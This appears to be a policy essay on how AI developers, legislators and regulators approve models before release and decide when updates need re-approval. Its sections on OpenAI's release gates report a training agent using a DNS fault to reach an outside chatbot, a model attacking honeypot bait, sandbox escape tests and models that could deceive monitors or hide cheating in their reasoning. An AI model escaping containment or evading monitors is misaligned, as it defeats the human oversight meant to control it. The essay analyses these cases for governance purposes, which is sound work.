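OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company, so they know the model well but share an employer with the people who want to release it. At Anthropic, experts draft the risk assessment, and then other staff are asked to look for gaps and weak methods. Anthropic also shares the complete report with at least 200 employees, some of whom will know enough to spot an error.

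Outside review is less certain, because Anthropic's policy requires it only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, can ask for a review in other cases. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report before sending it to the Board, so the outside comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic calls the process an experiment and hopes to complete outside reviews earlier in future.

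OpenAI promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test Astra. Twenty-five days later it announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. Outside testers could have had only part of that time to test the safeguards, because OpenAI was still strengthening them.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, after allowing several months for earlier ones. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods partly to more efficient, automated testing. Automation can repeat known tests quickly, but it helps less with finding dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

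Testing more often can make each test less thorough. Anthropic used to repeat its full assessments every three months, but found that this schedule pushed its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months. A framework that sets a deadline for a test should therefore also specify how much access and time the testers need, or teams may meet the deadline with a weaker test.

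In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot that could give outside assessors more time. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Assessors already on site when a new model arrives do not have to spend the first week arranging access. But they may come to depend on the company's goodwill, which is presumably why the rules cover conflicts of interest.

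The decision then goes to the company's leadership, and the public learns of it from a system card or a similar document. For Astra, OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient and promised the details in a system card at launch. Readers therefore learned the conclusion before they could examine the full evidence. OpenAI has since released the model.

### OpenAI's gates before release

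Release is the last of several decisions about a model. OpenAI described the earlier ones on 18 November 2026, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model starts in research, moves to use by OpenAI's staff and may then go to the public. Before each move, a safety review examines the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a safety committee on the board of the OpenAI Foundation oversees them.

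In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's own behaviour to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to break out. Research can be riskier than public use in some ways, because the model has not finished its safety training and researchers may run it on an unusual scale. For example, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

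A model that passes the first gate gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before granting this access, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, replays records of past work in Codex to see how the new model would have behaved, and assesses how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it, so a reviewer should not treat reasoning that shows no sign of cheating as proof of good behaviour.

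Staff use then produces evidence for the release decision, much as a pilot does under a German works agreement. Before release, OpenAI reviews the alerts from this period and runs more tests, including outside tests for its most capable models. But employees rarely try to make a model help them commit crimes, so months of internal use without incident are better evidence of whether the model misbehaves on its own than of how well it resists criminal misuse.

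Requiring approval only at release would not have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards it then used for public models would have prevented the incident. Those safeguards did not help because the models involved were working in a research environment. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

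Another incident tested the new arrangements on 20 September. During training, an agent exploited a fault in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began investigating three minutes later. But OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. In August the company had said that when an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule applied here, staff took much longer than it allowed.

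OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent ways. It also has a central system, the Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But in September most of the delay seems to have come between the first human check and the decision to stop, which a faster switch would not shorten. An organisation with a similar system should record how long its staff take to decide, as well as how fast the software responds.

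### What the next model can reuse

When OpenAI has to approve Astra's successor, it can keep the two sources of harm, the order of the claims and the definition of the threshold. It can also reuse the approval scheme for security specialists, the machinery for stopping a job and the collection of known jailbreaks. OpenAI already runs old jailbreaks against new models to make sure the jailbreaks no longer work. A standing framework saves time here because reviewers can go straight to what has changed.

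The company has to produce new results for each model, including refusal rates, tests of dangerous abilities and checks on how easily people can monitor the model. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait in more than half of the honeypot tests and Astra never did, so one model's behaviour can be a poor guide to the next model's. A reviewer who had relied on Sol's results would have been badly wrong about Astra, and although Astra behaved better, the next model could behave worse.

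Some evidence about a company's own systems also depends on the model used to test them. Suppose OpenAI shows that Astra cannot escape from the research environment. A more capable successor may find a gap that Astra missed, even if the environment hasn't changed, so this result, like the tests of Astra itself, doesn't carry over to the successor. The same is true of tests of a monitor, which a more capable model might learn to deceive.

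The tests can become less useful over time. Astra has already saturated ExploitBench, and the 20 newer flaws will be less informative once descriptions of them enter training data. A developer can reuse the method of collecting flaws that became public after training, but has to find new flaws each time. Reviewers should plan for this work even if the safety case appears almost complete.

A safety case that appeals to experience with earlier models, as Anthropic's August Risk Report does, should explain how the new model differs from them and give test results for the differences that matter, because a long record of safe models may cover only models that were too weak to do serious harm.

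### One report on many models

Anthropic assesses risk most broadly in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers some internal models that pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

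A report on all models can cover risks that reviewers of a single model might miss. Suppose three models each have modest access to Anthropic's training systems, and one team monitors all three. Reviewers of each model might find the monitoring adequate, even though the team could not handle alarms from all three at once. People writing a joint report have a reason to add up the demands on the team. They also have time to examine the company's safeguards as a whole, because they aren't working toward a launch date a few days away.

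In the report, Anthropic has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks and review its earlier decisions. If it started using a risky model internally between two reports, it discusses in the next one whether that decision still looks reasonable. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a report, it commits to either following the description or reporting the deviation. The description becomes part of the standing framework for later models, at least until Anthropic announces a change.

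The drawback is delay. If Anthropic releases a model the day after the date a Risk Report covers, and takes the full six months to publish the next report, the model could be in use for almost seven months before a Risk Report covers it. This may not matter for a model that differs little from its predecessors, and such a model will usually have a system card.

Anthropic publishes a separate analysis between reports when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all the models whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. It also does so when it determines that an internal model poses a significantly higher risk from misalignment or automated research. For internal models, it has 30 days to publish, counted from that determination rather than from the day staff start using the model. A slow assessment therefore delays the deadline.

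Approving each model separately puts the argument closer to the decision, while a periodic report allows a more thorough look at everything the company runs. Anthropic's arrangement uses both, and it depends on judging whether a new model is "significantly" more capable. Outsiders could check that judgement more easily if Anthropic recorded it and the test results behind it for every release, including those it decided did not need a separate analysis.

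## Meeting laws that require both a framework and a report on each model

A developer that ignored its own safety framework used to risk little more than its reputation. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since given frameworks legal weight, and all three also expect a report on each model. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, developers can follow a code of practice to show they comply with the AI Act.

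### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill on frontier models. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes its successor, SB 53, as "very light-touch" and reliant on transparency. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

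AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the statute. The statute covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to *large frontier developers*, which together with their affiliates had annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include how it sets capability thresholds, when it applies safeguards, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages risks from internal use. The law lists the topics but lets the developer decide its approach to each, so a company could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining that it uses them when it sees fit.

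The framework also needs to cover only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. An attack in which a hacker closely supervised the model would probably fall outside this definition, although OpenAI's safeguards for Astra are partly aimed at such hackers.

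The second tier is a transparency report, which the developer publishes before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report, so companies that already publish one have little new to write.

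"Deploy" here means making the model available to someone outside the company, so an internal research model like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in needs no transparency report. For internal use, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. The public cannot request these summaries under the state's public records law.

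A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a company that skipped three promised tests might have committed one violation or three.

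The Attorney General would often need an insider's report to learn that a test never took place. SB 53 therefore protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

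### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the Act close to California's law.

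The RAISE Act will require large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* also lists a transparency report, which must include much the same basic facts about the model as in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The New York and California laws differ mainly in who regulates. New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules and enforce the Act, whereas California leaves enforcement to the Attorney General and gives no agency comparable power to say what a framework must contain. The department could use its rules to clarify vague duties. Until it does, developers can presumably start from the documents they prepared for California.

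Federal action could still weaken both laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order does not repeal a state law, but SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it.

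### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, to assess and reduce *systemic risks* (roughly, risks of large-scale harm) from the most capable general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to do this. According to the code, providers can choose to rely on the chapter as a guide, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission says the chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

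A provider that signs the Code has to adopt a more specific framework than California requires. In it, the provider defines tiers of risk, explains which risks are acceptable and why, describes the safeguards each tier would need, and estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The provider has to confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts its model on the market.

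The framework also sets *trigger points* for lighter evaluations, which can be automated tests. These points might come after a certain amount of training or when more people gain access. If the results are worrying, the provider looks more closely or starts a full assessment. Whatever the results, it must complete a full assessment before release. In that assessment, it identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It can reuse parts of an earlier assessment of the same model that are still appropriate.

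The provider puts the result in a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, the assessment and the safeguards, and gives the provider's reasons for going ahead. The provider submits it by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has sent an interim version. The provider also sends the AI Office the unredacted framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it.

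At least once a year, the provider must assess whether its framework is still adequate and list any cases in which it failed to follow the framework, with the reasons. California requires an annual review of the framework but no such list, so EU officials have a better chance than California's of learning about a skipped test without a whistleblower.

Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can follow up on these documents by demanding further information, testing the model itself or requiring extra safeguards. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. From August 2026 it can fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros.

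| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public, and the developer must comply with it | Public, and the developer must adhere to it | Unredacted copy to the AI Office |
| Report on a model | Public, by the time of deployment | Public | To the AI Office, by the time of release or shortly after |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
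| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of turnover or 15 million euros |
| Regulator's permission before release | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code has lighter requirements for a model that resembles one the provider has already assessed. Independent outside evaluators normally have to test a model, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a provider can skip this step if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the provider of a similarly safe model also does not have to publish a summary of its model report. The provider must still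 do its own assessment of the model.

The Code makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. The older model, called the safe reference model, must have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The new one then has to meet three conditions:

- The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
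- The provider knows of no difference in architecture, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk.

Suppose a provider has fully assessed a model called A and now wants to release B, which is smaller and cheaper. B scored lower than A on a test of dangerous biology (61 percent versus 64) but higher on a test of hacking (57 percent versus 52). B can also use a web browser, which A cannot.

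B's biology score is lower, but the browser may create a new danger because B could order laboratory supplies for someone who would not know what to buy. If the provider removes the browser, B probably qualifies for biology. For hacking, the provider would have to argue that an increase of five percentage points is minor, which is difficult if the increase comes from the hardest tasks. The provider will therefore probably have to hire outside evaluators for hacking, even if it can do without them for biology.

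A provider that wanted to avoid this could choose an easier test on which A and B both score 100 percent, as Astra did on ExploitBench. It could also test B less thoroughly. A model that solves a task in 20 percent of attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 percent of the time. If A's score counted the best of ten attempts and B's counted only one, B could look much weaker than A even with the same ability.

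The third condition has a different weakness, which is that a provider can meet it by not looking for differences between the models. Outside evaluators might find one, but the provider no longer needs them once it has declared the models similar. The AI Office could guard against this by asking for both models' test results under identical conditions, including the same tools and number of attempts.

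A provider can decide how to make these comparisons before it has a particular model to defend. The template framework from METR (2025) has a section for this. If the provider fixed the benchmarks and the largest acceptable increase there, it would be harder to choose a favourable test later.

### Breaking a framework or changing it first

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework to get outside testing for every model above a certain threshold. The developer wants to release such a model on 10 March, but the testers need another month.

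If the developer releases the model anyway, it breaks its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California. If it also claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework, that statement may be a second violation.

The developer could instead delete the promise on 9 March. SB 53 would require it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, by 8 April, but not to get anyone's consent. The law does not say the justification has to be good. The public would get the same untested model on the same day, but the developer would have a much stronger defence.

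The defence is weaker if the developer waits until April to publish. The law requires the developer to comply with a published framework, and on 10 March the published version still contained the promise. The Attorney General could argue that the old version applied, and the statute does not clearly settle the point. A cautious developer would publish the change before the release.

Changing the framework helps a provider less in the EU. The provider has to record how and why it made the change, and the revised framework must still be at least state of the art. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks comes from the AI Act itself, so it stays the same whatever the provider deletes from its framework. The Commission could find that a provider broke the law even though it fully followed its new framework. A provider that departs from its framework but protects the public equally well by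 other means can reasonably argue that it complied with the Act.

A law that made frameworks hard to change could hold developers to outdated tests. California's penalty already gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer promises that are too vague to break. Making frameworks hard to change would strengthen that incentive, unless the law specified the minimum a framework must contain, as the EU Code does to some extent.

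### Who can stop a release

None of the three arrangements requires a regulator to approve a model before its release. SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report when it deploys a model, which leaves no time for anyone to object beforehand, and the law gives no agency the power to block the model. The law firms' descriptions of the RAISE Act mention frameworks, disclosures and incident reports, but not a licensing requirement.

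The EU Code comes closest to case-by-case approval, because the provider must decide whether the risks are acceptable and may not proceed if they are not. But the signatories make the "go/no-go decisions" themselves, as the Code's wording in a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows. A provider must state in its framework whether governments or other outsiders influence that decision, and it may answer that they do not.

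The Commission can still order a recall, but by then hospitals and companies may depend on the model. FedRAMP's reviewers had the same problem with GCC High. This is probably the best practical argument for checking models before release.

### Proposals for a government check

The US government moved towards such checks in 2026 without making them compulsory. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reported that OpenAI agreed in June to let the government review its models before release under an executive order from President Trump. Servan (2026), in *OpenAI accepte un contrôle américain avant de lâcher ses IA*, described the review as voluntary and limited to 30 days. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that later that month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages,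 with approval for each customer. Approving each customer would be stricter than approving the model as a whole, but the request covered only one model, and the next developer could not know whether it would receive a similar request.

In September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

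Some developers have asked for more than this. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates" and independent assessment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive also endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews. An audit requirement alone would not make release subject to approval, since a company could still release a model after a critical audit.

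On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, where they said they want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with the limits changing over time. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the second principle, under which passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". The first check would be how well people can monitor the model.

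Checks at capability levels would be much less frequent than checks on every release. If a developer released eight models in a year and two of them reached a new level, 30-day reviews of every release would take 240 days, while reviews of only those two would take 60. Checks at capability levels could also happen earlier, before the developer trains a more capable model, and so cover dangers from internal use. But someone has to determine reliably when a model has reached a new level.

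OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, alongside other tests, to help decide this. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. It equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to saturate, but it depends on the text and on how a model divides that text into pieces, so developers would have to agree on a common method. It also reveals little about particular dangers. Further training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a regulator that relied on perplexity alone could miss a model like Astra.

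OpenAI's main argument for shared rules is that a company that holds back on its own falls behind its competitors. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its commitment to pause. If every developer had to pass the same check, a cautious developer would no longer be at a disadvantage, at least against rivals under the same law.

Downes regards the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, which is a little harsh, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a developer that failed to do so. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass the monitoring check, and that an agreement would need to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. If the developer filled both roles, the proposal would add little to existing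 safety frameworks.

Giving those roles to a government agency would create other problems. The agency would need people who understand the newest models, and most of those people work for the developers. It could also develop a backlog, as FedRAMP did. A deadline would limit the delay, but 30 days may be too short for a thorough test, as the experience of GPT-4's testers suggests. A careless approval could make matters worse if customers took it as proof that the model was safe.

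Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a broader proposal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (June 2026) wrote that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough" and that AI can change completely in the years Congress may take to act. The slow pace of legislation is a reason to write the procedure into law and let a regulator update the thresholds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. He opposes a complete halt because he thinks it is infeasible and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

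Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects AI legislation to have better prospects once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but says the White House may resist it.

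## Deciding when an update needs a fresh approval

Any check before release, whether by a regulator, a works council or the developer, covers the system as it exists that day, and AI systems usually change afterwards. The vendor of a meeting assistant may replace the underlying model in spring and connect the assistant to the company's email in summer, and by autumn a department may be using the transcripts to settle complaints about staff. The assistant still has its original approval, but the people who approved it considered none of these changes.

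Medical regulators have the same problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, but manufacturers of AI devices expect to change their products.

A framework has to define a *material change*, a change to an approved system large enough to require a new approval. If every update needed a new approval, a vendor that released changes each week would keep reviewers permanently busy, and urgent security fixes would have to wait for review.

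### What can trigger a new approval

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | An assistant that starts sending emails on its own | An old function that gets worse |
| New data | Retraining on different patients, or access to another database | A new model that uses the same data differently |
| New purpose | Transcripts that managers start using in appraisals | Informal use that nobody reports |
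| New users | A tool for doctors that the manufacturer now offers to patients | The same users checking the results less carefully |
| Elapsed time | Slow decline, and changes in the workplace around the tool | Harm between two review dates |
| An incident | Problems that nobody predicted | Harm that nobody has noticed |

For AI, the obvious trigger for a fresh approval is a new capability, and Anthropic uses this trigger when deciding whether a new model needs its own analysis between Risk Reports. But it works only if someone tests for new capabilities, since a retrained model can gain one that the vendor's release notes don't mention.

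An AI system's purpose can change without any update. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) cites a review which found that nearly one-fifth of AI devices on the American market were advertised as having abilities beyond the uses the FDA had cleared. If this happens under a regulator that can seize products, it probably happens in offices too.

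Incidents are a poor way to detect a gradual decline in performance. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture such a decline because it is not a reportable event. If a program that used to miss five tumours in a hundred begins to miss six, no single missed tumour shows that anything has changed.

Scheduled reviews catch some of this, but the first one should come early. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that recalls of AI devices were uncommon, but that they clustered soon after clearance and mostly involved products without clinical validation. An organisation could review a new tool after three months and then once a year. It still needs the other triggers, because if a tool gains access to the payroll in February, the review should not wait until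 December.

### Update clauses in works agreements

Under the bayme vbm template, the works agreement on a system also covers its updates in principle. The employer does not have to mention updates that only improve security or stability. It tells the works council about other updates, for which it may pass on the vendor's description, and must always report new functional modules. The two sides need a new works agreement only if an update fundamentally changes something that falls under the council's statutory rights or that their existing agreements regulate.

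Suppose the meeting assistant receives three updates. The first stops the program from crashing, so the employer can install it without telling anyone. The second adds a translation module, and the employer sends a notice. The third shows managers how long each employee speaks, which is a new way to monitor performance and very likely requires a new agreement.

The fourth update is the hardest to classify. It replaces the underlying model but adds no module, and the vendor notes only that summaries are now better. The new model might attribute statements to the wrong person more often when people speak with an accent. The council would have little reason to object, because the vendor doesn't mention this and the employer may not know it either.

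Brenscheidt also advises employers to renegotiate material changes and only give notice of the rest, but adds a defined period for the council to review each notice. Without this distinction, according to the toolkit, every retrained model could lead to another round of negotiation. The review period helps the council only if the agreement also specifies what happens when the council objects.

The options that Gehrmann and colleagues list include criteria for which changes must go back to the council, an exemption for minor changes such as bug fixes, and a time limit on the approval combined with an evaluation. A time limit shifts some of the work to the employer, which has to ask for a renewal even if nobody has noticed a change.

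Gehrmann and colleagues also argue, from the companies' point of view, that co-determination should apply to a central platform such as Microsoft's office software rather than to each application. An AI component added to that platform would then usually need no separate approval. This is reasonable for a better spelling checker but harder to defend for an assistant that can search all the messages a manager has access to, because the people who negotiated the platform agreement may never have considered how easily a manager could ask it about one employee. A works council could argue that such an assistant is a new means of monitoring and therefore subject to its veto.

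The clauses also have to specify whether the employer can introduce an update while the two sides are still arguing about it. Under the bayme vbm template it can, even if they disagree about whether the update needs a new agreement. The template includes alternative wording for the clause on first introduction, but not for the one on updates. An employer could therefore get a modest tool approved and add the controversial function later.

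A fairer clause would let security fixes go in immediately but keep new functions switched off until the review period had passed or, if the council objected, until the dispute was over. This works only if the vendor lets customers switch off individual functions, so the employer should ask about it before buying. Replacing the underlying model is harder to delay, so the two sides can agree in advance on a test for it.

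### Change plans for medical AI

Manufacturers often know months ahead what they intend to change. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device application. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another application. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts a plan should contain, and the 2025 version keeps them.

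The first part describes the planned changes. The FDA recommends keeping these to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each one, the manufacturer says whether people or software will carry it out, whether the update will be the same on every device or differ between hospitals, and how often it expects to update.

The test protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, and it fixes the pass marks in advance. The test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different sites. The protocol also covers how users will learn about an update and how the manufacturer will monitor the device afterwards. The guidance suggests considering whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version.

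The last part is an impact assessment. It weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will keep the device safe and effective.

When an update is ready, the manufacturer checks whether the change is in the plan and whether the update followed the protocol. If both are true, the manufacturer records the change and releases the update. Otherwise the update will probably need a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan and sells the device anyway risks a seizure or an injunction.

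The FDA illustrates the limits with invented devices, including software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original device. In one scenario, the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot add this to the device's approved uses without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

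Another example is a program that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors. Its plan covers additional smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard. It does not cover a heat-sensing camera, or a version that tells patients directly whether to see a dermatologist. The patient version might use almost identical software, but a patient may misunderstand a result that a doctor would question.

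A change covered by the plan can still fail the second check. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a program that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer needs to submit a new application, even if the new standard is just as good. This strict rule prevents manufacturers from choosing an easier test after seeing the results.

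Changes to a device's intended use cannot go into a plan. The FDA also thinks most changes to the specific conditions or patients a device is for would be too hard to judge in advance.

Fibresolve, an AI device that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has used such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the updated version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, and that no patient's data could appear in both training and testing.

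Few AI-enabled medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4 percent) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 percent), though the two studies may have counted differently.

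Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. One possible reason is that a manufacturer has to know in some detail what it will change, which is difficult when better methods appear every few months. Of the plans the team found, 72 percent reported the three parts and a way of notifying users, which were all the elements the team looked for. The other plans may only have had short public summaries.

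The EU AI Act has a similar exception. After a "substantial modification", a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) unless the provider defined the change during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this definition must be. A provider could write "improvements to accuracy" and claim that this covers almost any retraining. The FDA's approach is the better model because it requires specific changes with specific tests.

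A works council and an employer could write a short plan of this kind for the meeting assistant. It might let the vendor replace the underlying model if the new version misattributes no more than 4 percent of statements in a set of sample recordings, and no more than 5 percent for any group of speakers. Any change that gives managers new information about an employee would fall outside the plan. The employer would then have to test the fourth update, which came with an uninformative note, before relying on it.

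### How small updates add up

Testing each update can still let a system get worse over time if the test only compares the new version with the previous one. In an invented example, a meeting assistant at first attributes 4 percent of statements to the wrong person, and each update raises that rate by 5 percent of its current value. The framework requires a full review if the rate rises by more than 20 percent, but no update exceeds that limit when compared only with the version before it.

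The first update raises the error rate from 4 to 4.2 percent, a 5 percent increase that is well within the limit. Each later update raises the rate by the same proportion, so it also stays within the limit when reviewers compare it with the version before. After 20 updates the rate is 4 × 1.05²⁰, or about 10.6 percent. That is about 2.65 times the original rate, and none of the updates needed a fresh approval.

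The result is different if reviewers compare each update with the *reviewed baseline*, the last version that received a full review.

| Update | Error rate | Rise over the previous version | Rise over the first approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 4.63% | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 4.86% | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 10.61% | 5% | 165% |

The fourth update now exceeds the limit and triggers a review. If the reviewers accept it, it becomes the new baseline, and the next review comes at the eighth update. Over 20 updates there would be five reviews.

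Even with these reviews, the error rate still reaches 10.6 percent if reviewers approve the system every time, perhaps because each rise looks tolerable. An organisation that wants a firm cap needs a second limit, measured against the version it first approved. If that limit is 50 percent above the original error rate, the ninth update exceeds it, regardless of what reviewers accepted earlier.

Comparing with the baseline also makes the decline easier to measure. If the employer checks 10,000 statements for each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A rise from 4 to 4.2 percent is then too small to distinguish from chance, but a rise from 4 to 4.86 percent, at the fourth update, is about three times the standard error and unlikely to be chance. With only 1,000 statements, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and even the larger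 rise could be missed.

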